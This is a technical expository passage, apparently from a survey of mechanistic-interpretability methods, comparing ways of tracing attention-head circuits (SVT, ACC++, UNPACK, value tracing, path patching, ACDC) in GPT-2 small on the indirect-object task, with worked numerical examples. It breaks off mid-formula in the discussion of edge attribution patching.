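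The concern is realistic for GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues grouped ACC++ circuits from individual prompts by their shared edges and slices, and each order of the names formed its own group. In the typical circuit for prompts where the indirect object comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure instead of the signal for the second item in a pair.

They represent each group by the member circuit closest on average to the others, so every path in it comes from a real prompt. A tracer using SVT could do the same before combining counts.

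### What holds attention back

SVT keeps only positive contributions to the score of the attended token. A head can also raise the attention on "Mary" by lowering the score of "John". For example, suppose both names have a scaled score of 3 and the other tokens are negligible, so each name receives half the attention. If a head lowers the score of "John" to 0, the weight on "Mary" rises to 95%, but SVT assigns that head no contribution because the score of "Mary" hasn't changed.

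This makes it surprising that SVT finds S-inhibition heads, since Wang and colleagues characterise them by their effect on attention to the subject. The trace for "Jack and Kelly" suggests an explanation. Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the last token that other heads wrote at "Kelly", and this match increases head 9.9's attention to "Kelly". SVT can detect this effect on the indirect object's own score, even if head 8.6's main effect is to reduce attention to the subject.

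Contributions that lower the attended token's score are missing too. If one head raises the score by 20 points and another lowers it by 15, the graph contains only the first. If the second head keeps the downstream head from firing on a prompt, the graph contains neither. SVT is therefore better at explaining why a name mover attended to "Mary" than at explaining why it failed to.

### Continuing through MLPs and diffuse attention

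The trace also omits MLPs, both as contributors and as steps in a path, although GPT-2 small fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer. If an upstream head affects a downstream head only because an MLP transforms its output, SVT has no edge between them. ACC++ counts MLPs as contributors but doesn't trace upstream from them.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a recursion that continues through MLPs and has no firing rule. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit and divides this credit among earlier components. A head's credit goes first to the source tokens it attended to, then to the components that wrote to those positions, according to their effect on the attention score. An MLP's credit goes to its neurons, then to the components that activated them. UNPACK prunes paths with very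 little credit and follows the rest back to the token embeddings. Credit can be negative, so the result includes paths that count against the correct answer.

On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK gave the indirect object more credit than any other token 97% of the time. The answer appears in the prompt, so this could partly reflect simple copying. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the two mentions of the subject. The first mention kept strong credit while the second lost it, which did not happen in control prompts with three different names. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the method also recovered three connections described in the 2022 work, including whether each used the query, key or value.

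The wider coverage requires assumptions that SVT doesn't make. After the first step, UNPACK splits a head's credit according to its attention weights alone, regardless of the size of the vector the head copied from each token. When it traces all three inputs, it gives a third of the credit each to the query, key and value, even for a head whose behaviour depends mainly on one of them. The split also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because dividing by a small total produces very large shares. Chen and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum size for the denominator, but the credits then no longer add up exactly to the original amount.

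## Selecting edges by their effect on the attention weight

SVT draws an edge from an upstream head to a downstream head if the upstream head supplied a large share of the score that the downstream head gave to one token. But the upstream head may not have influenced the attention, because it may have raised every other token's score by the same amount. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) replaced the share of the score with a counterfactual test. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for what earlier components wrote that the downstream head needed to attend to the token. ACC++, the 2026 revision, applies this test to the attention weight itself.

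### What would have stopped the attention

ACC starts from one downstream head and one pair of tokens. It looks for the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace of the residual stream such that the head would not have attended to the source token if those components had not written into that subspace.

This definition covers the inhibition that SVT leaves out, such as a head that keeps attention on "Mary" by lowering the score of "John".

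Franco and Crovella describe two difficulties. There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and the softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among contributors. They restrict the search to subspaces spanned by the head's singular vectors, and they replace the softmax with a linear quantity called relative attention:

relative attention(i, j) = score(i, j) − average score of all other source tokens

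Each score is linear in the source token's vector, so this equals x_i^T Ω (x_j − x̄), where x̄ is the average vector of the other source tokens. It therefore splits into slices and upstream contributions just as a single score does.

Relative attention is useful because, under the softmax, it must be positive whenever the attended token's weight is above 1/n, where n is the number of available tokens. A weight above 1/n means that the attended token's exponentiated score exceeds the average exponentiated score of the others. That average is at least as large as the exponential of their average score, because the exponential function curves upwards. So the attended token's score must exceed the others' average score.

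ACC first picks the fewest slices whose terms add up to at least the total relative attention. This is SVT's noise rule applied to a different quantity. ACC then divides the relative attention within the selected slices among the upstream components and picks the fewest components that together account for the total. In 2024, Franco and Crovella had suggested that a better rule for choosing slices might take advantage of the ones a head reuses often, but ACC doesn't do this.

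Removing what these components wrote in the selected slices brings relative attention to zero or below. The token's weight is then at most 1/n, which is what it would get if the head attended equally to all n tokens.

Changing the quantity changes which slice and head are selected in the running example. The downstream head has Ω = diag(4, 1, 1) and a destination vector of (2, 1, 3), and the two source tokens have the vectors (3, 2, −1) and (3, −1, −1). The source vectors differ by (0, 3, 0), so relative attention is 3 and comes entirely from slice 2. ACC selects slice 2 and head C, which wrote (0, 1, 0) at the destination. SVT selects slice 1 and head A, which raises both scores by 18 and so doesn't change how attention is divided between the two tokens.

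Restricting the search to singular vectors also rules out a trivial answer. For any head and any pair of tokens, removing the destination token's component along the single direction Ω(x_j − x̄) brings relative attention to zero. An unrestricted search could therefore always return that direction, which usually differs from pair to pair. A head's singular vectors are the same on every prompt, so finding that a few of them are enough is informative.

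### Where the linear stand-in asks for too much

A token that receives more than 1/n of the attention weight always has positive relative attention, but a token with positive relative attention can still receive less than 1/n. This is because the average counts all competing scores equally, while the softmax gives most of the influence to the highest ones.

If 14 source tokens have scaled scores of 5 for "Mary", 5 for "John" and 0 for each of the other 12, the weight on "Mary" is 0.48. Its relative attention is 5 − 5/13 = 4.6, so ACC has to find contributions that total 4.6 points. But lowering the score for "Mary" by 2.5 points would reduce its weight to 1/14. To account for the other 2.1 points, ACC can include components and slices that the attention didn't depend on.

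*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) identifies this excess as a source of noise in ACC's traces. Its method, ACC++, drops relative attention and looks for a small set of signals whose removal would push the actual attention weight below a threshold. ACC appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025. Boston University's *Mechanistic Interpretability* page lists the ACC++ paper as a technical report that also appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop.

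### Building the table of contributions

A candidate signal in ACC++ is what one upstream component wrote along one singular direction. A layer-9 head in GPT-2 small has 118 upstream components (108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding), which gives 7,552 candidates across 64 directions. Together, the candidates make up only the part of the residual stream that affects the head's attention, since nothing outside those directions does.

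ACC++ works out how much each candidate adds to the scaled score of every source token. For component a and slice k, the amounts are

- at the destination: (o_i^a · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_j) / √r
- at the source: (x_i · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · o_j^a) / √r

The result is a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each source token. In a 14-token prompt, the table for a layer-9 head at the last token has 105,728 entries. Each column adds up to that token's scaled score after the tracer corrects for biases and rotary positions. The destination and source sides each have their own table, and ACC++ solves them separately.

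All of this uses vectors from a single ordinary run of the model, because the removals are calculated from the table's entries.

### Ranking the candidates

The next step estimates how much each candidate contributed to the weight on the attended token. The slope of the softmax at the actual scores would measure this poorly, because when a head already puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weight, so every candidate looks unimportant.

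ACC++ therefore uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over a path. The path starts with all scores at zero, where every token has a weight of 1/n, and raises them in proportion to their actual values. A candidate's attribution for attention to token j is

∫ p_j(t) × (C_j − Σ_m p_m(t) C_m) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here C_m is the amount the candidate adds to the scaled score of source token m, and p_m(t) is the weight on m when all the scaled scores are multiplied by t. The bracket is the amount the candidate adds to the attended token's scaled score minus the weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores, so a candidate that adds the same amount to every score has an attribution of zero. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral in 64 steps. The attributions of all the candidates add up to the actual weight minus 1/n.

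For a small example, let "Mary" and "John" be the only source tokens, with three candidates that add the following amounts to their scaled scores:

| Candidate | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Attribution | Weight on "Mary" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.190 | 0.953 |
| All three | 8 | 6 | 0.381 | 0.500 |

With all three present, "Mary" scores 8 and "John" scores 6, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.881. Candidate 1 supplies most of Mary's score, but removing it doesn't change the weight because the two scores still differ by 2. Removing candidate 2 lowers Mary's score to 5 and leaves John's at 6, which reduces Mary's weight to 0.269.

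With two tokens, the attributions are easy to calculate by hand. The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.881 as the difference in scores grows from 0 to 2, an average of 0.190 per point. The candidates contribute 0, 3 and −1 points to the difference, so their attributions are 0, 0.571 and −0.190. These sum to 0.381, the total rise in the weight.

An attribution doesn't predict the effect of removing a candidate. Candidate 2 has an attribution of 0.571, but removing it lowers the weight by 0.612. Candidate 3 has an attribution of −0.190, but removing it raises the weight by only 0.072. ACC++ uses the attributions only to decide the order of removal and recalculates the weight from the remaining rows of the table.

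The same calculation also credits inhibition. If a head lowers the scaled score of "John" from 3 to 0 while "Mary" stays at 3, the head's row in the destination table is (0, −3) and its attribution is 0.453, the entire increase in the weight on "Mary".

### Removing candidates until the attention falls

ACC++ removes the candidate with the highest attribution, recalculates the attention weight, and repeats this until the weight is at or below k/n, where n is the number of tokens the head could attend to and k is a constant between 1.5 and 2.5. The removed candidates are the selected signals. In the example with two source tokens, k = 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.75. The initial weight of 0.881 is above this threshold, and removing candidate 2 is enough to end the search.

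This rule handles redundancy better than a test that removes one component at a time. If two heads write the same signal and either is enough to keep the attention weight high, removing just one may leave the weight high. ACC++ keeps removing components until the attention is gone, so it can find both heads.

Selecting edges this way can also leave out components that influenced the attention weight. If removing two strong signals brings the weight below the threshold, a third signal that also raised the weight gets no edge.

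To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ repeats this search for each upstream head it selects, at the tokens where that head attended. ACC++ also uses the threshold to decide which attention weights are large enough to follow. At the last token of a 14-token prompt, k = 2.5 gives a cutoff of 0.179, so ACC++ can follow up to five source tokens from one head. It can therefore trace diffuse attention that fails SVT's firing rule.

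### What a removal on the source side means

Removing a signal on the destination side changes only the query, and removing one on the source side changes only the keys, even when a token attends to itself and the same residual vector supplies both. Each search finds a set of signals whose removal from that side alone would end the attention. The two sets are therefore alternatives, and a tracer who removed signals from both sides would usually need to remove fewer.

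When ACC++ removes a candidate on the source side, it removes what the component wrote along v_k at every source token, not only at the attended one. Candidate 1 in the example adds 5 to both names' scores, so it doesn't affect how the head divides attention between them. Removing it only at "Mary" would leave scores of 3 and 6 and a weight of 0.047, which would make an irrelevant signal look decisive.

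The cost is that the edge no longer clearly runs through one token. Suppose "Mary" has a scaled score of 3 and "John" a scaled score of 0, and that an upstream head added 0.5 at "Mary" and −2.5 at "John" along one direction:

| Where the tracer removes the head's signal | "Mary" | "John" | Weight on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| At "Mary" only | 2.5 | 0 | 0.924 |
| At "John" only | 3 | 2.5 | 0.622 |
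| At both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.500 |

ACC++ would correctly select this signal, but an edge drawn through "Mary" would be misleading because nearly all of the effect comes from what the head wrote at "John". Anyone tracing further upstream from "Mary" would then examine the head's attention at the wrong token.

A tracer can check this from the contribution table by reading each selected source signal's amount in each column and repeating the removal at one token at a time. An edge through the attended token is well supported if removing the signal there lowers the attention weight and the amounts at other tokens are small. If the component adds a large amount to every token, the differences between tokens are more informative than any single column.

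### Smaller graphs and simpler signals

Franco and colleagues repeated the ACC experiments on IOI, year completion, and a task that requires a pronoun matching a person's gender. On all three tasks, ACC++ produced graphs with fewer nodes and edges on average, and a typical node had fewer incoming signals.

Selecting slightly fewer heads at each step can make the graph much smaller, because every selected head may start a new branch. If ACC++ halved the number of contributors at every step, tracing back five steps would produce 1/32 as many branches. In practice branches often merge, so the size of the graph doesn't depend only on the average reduction per step.

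The saving at each step probably comes from both a better treatment of the softmax and a threshold that accepts more remaining attention. In the 14-token example, ACC needs to remove contributions worth 4.6 points. Using the actual attention weight reduces this to 2.5 points with a threshold of 1/14. Raising the threshold to 2.5/14, as ACC++ does with k = 2.5, reduces it further to 1.4 points. Running ACC++ with k = 1 would show how much of the difference in graph size is due to the threshold.

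A smaller graph is easier to read, but it may have lost real edges. Agreement with published circuits stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the discarded edges weren't part of those circuits.

ACC++ signals are also simpler than ACC signals. Franco and colleagues count the singular directions in each selected signal and find that most ACC++ signals use just one in all three models. This is partly because the two methods define a signal differently. ACC picks a set of slices for the token pair and measures every component's contribution to that whole subspace, so all components share the same directions. ACC++ picks each combination of component and direction separately, so a component can enter the trace with one direction even if other components use different ones. One direction from a component is often sufficient, but the head's decision as a whole may still depend on several.

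### Why the selected set may not be the smallest

ACC++ ranks its candidates once, before it removes any signals. This fixed ranking can fail when there are three source tokens, because removing signals changes the tokens' relative scores, and a candidate that was unimportant at first can become important. The problem doesn't arise with only two source tokens, because the attention weight then depends only on the difference between their scores, and removing the largest contributions to that difference first is always the quickest way to reduce it.

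In the following example, a head attends to "Mary", and four candidates lower the scores of the two competing tokens, "John" and "the". All other contributions cancel out.

| Candidate | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| J2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| T1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| T2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 0 | −6 | −6 |

"Mary" has a weight of 0.995. Both competitors have the same total score, so the attributions are proportional to the amounts 4, 2, 3 and 3. With k = 2, the threshold is 0.667. ACC++ selects three signals: removing J1 lowers the weight to 0.879, then removing T1 lowers it to 0.844, and then removing T2 lowers it to 0.468, which is below the threshold.

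Removing two edges would have been enough. Removing J1 and J2 returns "John" to the same score as "Mary" and brings the weight to 0.499. Removing T1 and T2 instead has the same effect through "the". The fixed ranking needs more removals because it splits them between the two competing tokens.

Recalculating the attributions after each removal would solve the problem here. Once J1 is removed, "John" is the stronger competitor, and J2 moves ahead of T1 and T2. An alternative that takes less computation is to put each selected signal back at the end and check whether the weight stays below the threshold. Restoring J1 leaves the weight at 0.499, so J1 was unnecessary. This check ensures that no single signal in the final set is unnecessary, though a quite different set might still be smaller.

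The example also has two smallest sets with no signals in common. Even an exhaustive search would have to choose between them arbitrarily, so T1 and T2 may have been equally necessary even if a trace lists J1 and J2. Franco and colleagues say they aim to find a small set, which describes the greedy procedure more accurately than "minimal", a word they also use.

### The choice of threshold

The threshold scales with 1/n because the attention weights over n available tokens add up to 1, so their average is 1/n. To choose k, Franco and colleagues multiplied every attention weight by its n and plotted the distribution for each model and task. A value of 1 on this scale is an equal share. They found a bend in the curves between 1.5 and 2.5, which separates the many weights close to an equal share from a smaller number of larger ones.

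The bend is a reasonable place to start looking for unusual attention, but it doesn't show how much attention a head needs to affect the model's output. The concentrated group also includes resting attention on the first token, so the bend may partly reflect the difference between this attention and everything else.

Lower values of k produce larger graphs because ACC++ follows more token pairs and has to remove more signals for each pair before it can stop. Franco and colleagues used k = 2.5 for IOI and k = 1.5 for a multilingual version of the task, so the sizes of the two sets of graphs aren't directly comparable. They acknowledge that the rule's effect in other settings is unclear.

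At the start of a text, the threshold can exceed 1. With k = 2.5, it is 2.5 at the first token, 1.25 at the second and 0.83 at the third, so no attention from the first two positions can qualify. In "When Mary and John went to the store", "Mary" is the second token, so ACC++ may record that an early head wrote to that position but can't follow that head's attention any further back.

If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, "Mary" is the fourth token and has a threshold of 0.625. Traces for the two name orders could therefore differ slightly even if the model used the same mechanism for both. A special token at the start of the text would lower the thresholds to 0.83 and 0.5, but they would still differ. The difference in thresholds can't explain the contrasting signals that head 9.9 receives in GPT-2 small, because 9.9 attends from the last token, where n is the same for both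 name orders.

Long texts have the opposite problem. With 1,000 available tokens and k = 2.5, ACC++ follows any attention weight above 0.25% and must keep removing signals until the weight falls to that level. For a token with a weight of 0.9, this means lowering its score relative to the other tokens by 8.2 points, compared with 3.7 points when only 14 tokens are available. The same weight can therefore have more edges in a longer text.

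A tracer can run the search at both ends of the range, k = 1.5 and k = 2.5, and report which edges occur in both graphs. For long prompts, the results are also worth comparing with those from a fixed cutoff, such as 10% of the attention, because the evidence for the range comes from tasks with short prompts.

### Where MLPs interrupt the trace

ACC++ doesn't trace upstream from MLPs, so a branch ends at an MLP even if the MLP used information that an attention head had moved to the token. For example, if head 2.2 supplied information to an MLP in layer 3 and head 5.9 read the MLP's output, the graph would contain an edge from the MLP to 5.9 but no edge from 2.2 to the MLP.

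To measure how much this matters at a particular step, a tracer can add up the positive attributions of the selected signals and calculate what fraction comes from MLPs. The heads in the graph account for most of the selected effect if this fraction is small. If it is large, the search has found the last components to write the signal but little about where the information came from. The fraction should accompany the graph, because two traces with the same number of edges can differ greatly in how much of the attention they follow back to earlier heads.

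## Tracing what a head copies through its value path

SVT, ACC and ACC++ trace what determines where a head attends, but not what it copies from there. The upstream heads that make a head attend to a token may not be the ones that wrote the information it copies, so explaining a head's output requires tracing its values as well.

### The contribution of an upstream head

Each source vector x_j is a sum of upstream outputs, so a head's output at destination token i splits into one term for each upstream component a and source token j:

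value contribution = A_ij (o_j^a)^T W_V W_O

As with queries and keys, the tracer first multiplies o_j^a by the downstream layer's scale factor for token j. Rotary positions need no correction because they affect only queries and keys. Biases are also simpler here. In Franco and Crovella's output formula, the value bias adds the same vector wherever the head attends, because the attention weights add up to 1.

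The value contribution is a full residual-stream vector, and much of it may have no effect on what happens next. To rank upstream heads, a tracer chooses a direction d that matters downstream and takes the dot product:

A_ij (o_j^a)^T W_V W_O d = A_ij (o_j^a · g), where g = W_V W_O d

The vector g is the same for every upstream head and source token, so the tracer computes it once. The choice of d depends on what the head feeds:

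- If the head acts directly on the output, d is the model's output vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John".
- If the head feeds another head's query, d can be Ω_next (x_Mary − x_John), where Ω_next belongs to that other head. The result is then the amount added to the difference between its scores for the two names.
- To find what the head copies into one slice of the next head's Ω, d is that slice's query-side direction u_k.

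Scoring heads along a single direction can miss a useful contribution. In the one-layer, two-head model that Adhikari trained on a symbolic version of IOI, one head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the other's pointed mostly along the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name. The first head would score near zero on logit difference, even though it raises the logits of the two names in the prompt relative to the other four.

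### When different heads supply the attention and the content

In a small example, a downstream head can attend to source tokens j and m. Its query gives each token a scaled score equal to the first number in the token's vector. Its OV matrix reads the second number and writes it along the third axis, which is the direction that matters next. Three upstream heads wrote to these tokens:

| Upstream head | Token | Output | Added to the token's scaled score | Value contribution | Downstream output without this head |
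|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker head | j | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Content head | j | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 | −0.36 |
| Rival head | m | (0, −3, 0) | 0 | 0.12 × (−3) = −0.36 | 2.64 |

Token j scores 2 and token m scores 0, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The downstream head's output along the third axis is 2.64 − 0.36 = 2.28. Tracing the keys leads only to the marker head, and the other two heads appear only when we trace the values.

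The value calculation holds attention fixed at the weights from the actual run, so it assigns no credit to the marker head. Yet removing that head would reduce the output to zero, because each of the two tokens would then receive half the attention and their contents would cancel out.

This is harder to notice when one upstream head supplies both the marker and the content. Suppose a single head wrote (2, 3, 0) at j. Removing its output from the values alone lowers the result by 2.64, and removing it from the keys alone lowers it by 2.28. Removing it from both lowers the result by 3.78, from 2.28 to −1.5. The two separate drops add up to 4.92, so they aren't shares of the head's total effect.

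A tracer can put both kinds of influence on the same scale by calculating how much the output changes when a token's score rises slightly. Differentiating the softmax gives the change along d for each point of scaled score:

A_ij (f_j − f̄)

Here f_j = x_j^T W_V W_O d is what the head would copy from j if it gave j all its attention, and f̄ is the weighted average of f_j over all source tokens. In the example, the change is 0.88 × (3 − 2.28) = 0.63 per point, so the marker head's 2 points account for about 1.26. This is well below the 2.28 lost by removing it, because the weight changes faster when the two scores are closer. Averaging the slope along a path that starts from equal scores, as ACC++ does for the attention weight, would give 2.28 here.

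If the head would copy the same amount along d from every token, every f_j in the formula equals f̄, so small changes in the attention scores have no effect on the output along d.

### Virtual heads

An upstream head's output is itself a weighted sum of what it copied from earlier tokens. Let head a attend from j to m with weight A^a_jm, and let head b attend from i to j with weight A^b_ij. What reaches i from m by this route is

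A^b_ij A^a_jm x_m^T OV_a OV_b

Adding this up over j multiplies the two heads' attention patterns, just as the formula multiplies their OV matrices. The result is called a virtual attention head. In the IOI sentence, duplicate-token head 3.0 attends from the second "John" to the first, and S-inhibition head 8.6 attends from "to" to the second "John". If their attention weights were 0.8 and 0.6, the pair would act like a single head that attends from "to" to the first "John" with weight 0.48.

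GPT-2 small has 9,504 virtual heads made of two heads and 380,160 made of three. Many of them will carry little information on a given prompt, because a small attention weight at any step shrinks everything that passes through it. Each head's OV matrix also has to read from the directions that the previous head's OV matrix writes to. The value composition score measures this overlap from the model's weights alone.

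A virtual head describes the vector moved from one token to another, but some of the information lies in why the upstream head attended where it did. Head 3.0 attends to the first "John" because the two names match. The OV product shows how the record of the earlier mention reaches "to", but the match depends on 3.0's queries and keys. Anyone who follows a value edge to 3.0 therefore still has to trace what directed its attention.

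### What the existing traces lack at the S-inhibition heads

Neither SVT nor ACC++ follows the value input at any step of its recursion. Franco and Crovella wanted to explain why a head attended where it did, and the edges Franco and colleagues define for ACC++ also cover only queries and keys.

The omission probably matters little for the name movers. In their copying test, Wang and colleagues applied these heads' OV matrices to a name token's vector just after the first MLP and could recover the name, so a name mover doesn't need later heads to add the name to that vector.

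The S-inhibition heads depend much more on what earlier heads wrote. In GPT-2 small, the vector at the second "John" can contain information about an earlier mention only if an attention head has brought it there. SVT and ACC++ can find the connections from heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which act through the S-inhibition heads' keys in the 2022 circuit. Heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 act through the values, so the two methods can include them only if they also affect a query or key somewhere in the trace. Even then, the value edges will be missing.

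In the ACC++ trace of the sentence about Jack and Kelly, the edges into head 8.6 explain its attention, but no edge shows which components supplied the signal it wrote for head 9.9.

To fill the gap in the Mary and John example, a tracer could calculate the following for every head a upstream of 8.6:

A_ij (o_j^a)^T W_V W_O Ω_9.9 (x_Mary − x_John) / 8

Here i is "to", j is the second "John", x_John is the vector at the first "John", and A_ij, W_V and W_O belong to 8.6. The result is how much head a added, through what 8.6 copied, to the difference between 9.9's scaled scores for the two names. If the published circuit is right, heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 should be among those with large positive values. Patching only 8.6's value input would check this independently.

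The resulting edge from 3.0 would be (3.0, 8.6, "to", second "John", value). The last entry has to distinguish a value from a key because a head computes both from the source token. Value edges also need their own cutoff. SVT's key contributions measure an effect on 8.6's attention, while these value contributions measure an effect on 9.9's, so a tracer can't add them together and keep 70% of the total.

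UNPACK does follow values, but it always gives them a fixed third of a head's credit.

### Removing one input at a time

Adhikari's study also tested the three inputs separately, in a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model had no MLPs or layer normalisation, and its residual stream had only eight dimensions. Each sequence gave two names, repeated one of them and ended with a marker where the model had to produce the other name. The first layer's head gathered information at the repeated name, and the second layer's head used it.

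Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value matrix, one matrix at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the query, 93.33 for the value and 26.67 for the key. If the model was perfect beforehand, it got 60, 56 and 16 of the 60 possible sequences wrong, respectively. According to the paper's abstract, the model combines information mainly through "query-key interactions", but the results section identifies queries and values, which fits the numbers better. Tracing only queries and keys would therefore miss the value connection, which this model depends on for nearly every sequence.

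The drops add up to 220 points, so they can't be shares of the first layer's importance. They may also overstate how much task information each input carried. Choosing at random between the two names would give 50% accuracy, but subtracting the first layer's output from the query or value left the model far below that. The intervention must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

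One possible reason is that the subtraction also removed the part of the first layer's output that is the same on every sequence, which the second head may rely on. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, possibly for this reason, so they used average outputs instead. Repeating Adhikari's experiment with averages would better separate the two effects. The test also covers all token positions at once, so it identifies the input but not the token.

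### Splitting a head's output by source token

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied a similar calculation to four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a sentence with two names blanked out and asked it to fill them in. Just before the model wrote the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the relation between the two names, such as parent and child, from these outputs.

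In the main test, the probe chose among five relations, given five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In every example, the first name was the subject of the relation.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's whole output | 89.7–91.1% |
| Each head's output from the subject's last token only | 64.6–65.3% |
| Output from the subject's last token, summed over heads | 59.6–60.2% |

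The subject's last token supplied some information about the relation, but the probe did much better with contributions from all tokens. We would expect this if other words in the sentence, such as a verb, express the relation.

To find those words, Popovič and Färber scored each source token. For each head, they projected A_ij x_j^T W_V W_O onto a direction from the trained probe, then added up the results. The direction was the probe's weights for the relation it predicted minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, where the relation was "crosses", high-scoring tokens included "crosses" and "bridge".

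A word like "bridge" might score high just because it often appears with that relation. To check this, Popovič and Färber compared each word's score with how characteristic the word was of the chosen relation in the training examples. The average rank correlation was about 0.1, and between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probe's errors fitted a strong pattern of this kind, so word association doesn't seem to explain most of the probe's mistakes.

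Popovič and Färber point out that the scores explain the probe's decision, which may rely on information the model doesn't use. They cite earlier work by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), who split heads' direct effects on the logits by source token. Using the logits ties the scores to the model's own prediction.

Popovič and Färber also carried each head's contribution into the next MLP by fixing the MLP's normalisation and gate values at those from the ordinary run. Probes on the resulting features were 88.4–90.9% accurate, so this step didn't improve classification. It does let a value trace continue into an MLP, but it requires holding more of the model's nonlinear behaviour constant.

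These scores use the whole vector x_j at each source token, so they show where a head copied from but not which component wrote the information there. The vector at "bridge" may include information that earlier heads copied from other words. Replacing x_j with each upstream output o_j^a would split the token's score among the components that wrote to x_j.

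## Finding edges by patching activations at each position

Patching replaces the activation passed along an edge with the one from another prompt and records how much the model's output changes. This measures query, key and value edges on the same scale. But it requires a second prompt, the choice of which affects the results, and usually more runs of the model.

### Path patching for one edge

Wang and colleagues found the connections in the 2022 IOI circuit by path patching. Consider the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9 at the last token. The clean prompt is the example sentence about Mary and John. The altered prompt has the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. The procedure is as follows:

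1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with every head fixed at its clean output, except that 8.6 writes its altered output at the last token. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation, and save the query that 9.9 would form.
3. Run the clean prompt once more without fixing any heads, but give 9.9 the saved query at the last token. Its keys and values stay as they were, and everything after 9.9 responds normally.
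4. Subtract the clean run's logit difference from the new one. A large drop means that the edge helped the model choose "Mary".

Fixing the other heads in step 2 prevents the upstream head from affecting the downstream head through them. If the upstream head were 7.9 instead, fixing 8.6's output would block the route from 7.9 through 8.6 to 9.9. The MLPs aren't fixed, so the result includes any effect that reaches 9.9 through an MLP.

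For a key or value edge, the tracer saves the key or value at one source token instead. Whether the key or the value is patched can change the sign of the result. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt it through their keys. Patching both at once would partly hide these effects.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They patched the queries of all the name movers together, so finding out which name mover an S-inhibition head feeds requires patching each one's queries separately. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended path patching to any set of paths through a network.

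The running example shows what we learn from patching beyond a share of the attention score. The downstream head H has Ω = diag(4, 1, 1) and a destination vector of (2, 1, 3). Its two source tokens, (3, 2, −1) and (3, −1, −1), have scores of 23 and 20, which we treat as already scaled, so the attention weights are 0.953 and 0.047. Suppose that full attention to the first token would add 2 to the logit difference and full attention to the second would subtract 2. H then contributes 1.81 to the logit difference.

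| Upstream head | Clean output | Altered output | New scores | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 17 and 14 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 19 and 22 | −3.62 |

A supplies most of the first token's score, but patching it lowers both scores by 6 and leaves the attention unchanged. Patching C reverses the attention weights. Path patching captures this difference without a rule for choosing slices, because the model computes the softmax.

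### From one edge at a time to all edges at once

Once the tracer has stored the outputs from both prompts, path patching needs two more runs for each edge. Testing all 427,680 candidate edges between heads in GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt would take about 855,000 runs. Automatic methods usually reduce this number by treating a connection as the same edge at every token. The model then has 32,491 edges, of which 28,512 connect two heads and the rest involve the embedding, an MLP or the output.

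*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with all the edges and works backwards from the output. It replaces one edge's activation with the altered value and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the resulting predicted probability distribution is from the full model's. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge and leaves it out while testing the remaining edges.

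Like ACC++, ACDC therefore handles redundancy better than separate tests do, but it keeps only one of two interchangeable edges. It removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the result can depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one task where it did.

Another test of ACDC used the year-completion task, where GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had previously found all 68 by hand.

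Another approach trains a mask over the whole model. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns how much to mix each component's clean activation with its altered one. Training balances agreement with the full model against the number of components kept, and rounding the mask to 0 or 1 gives the circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* instead prunes the edges between components, as a more scalable alternative to ACDC's greedy search.

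Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge as

(o_altered − o_clean) · g

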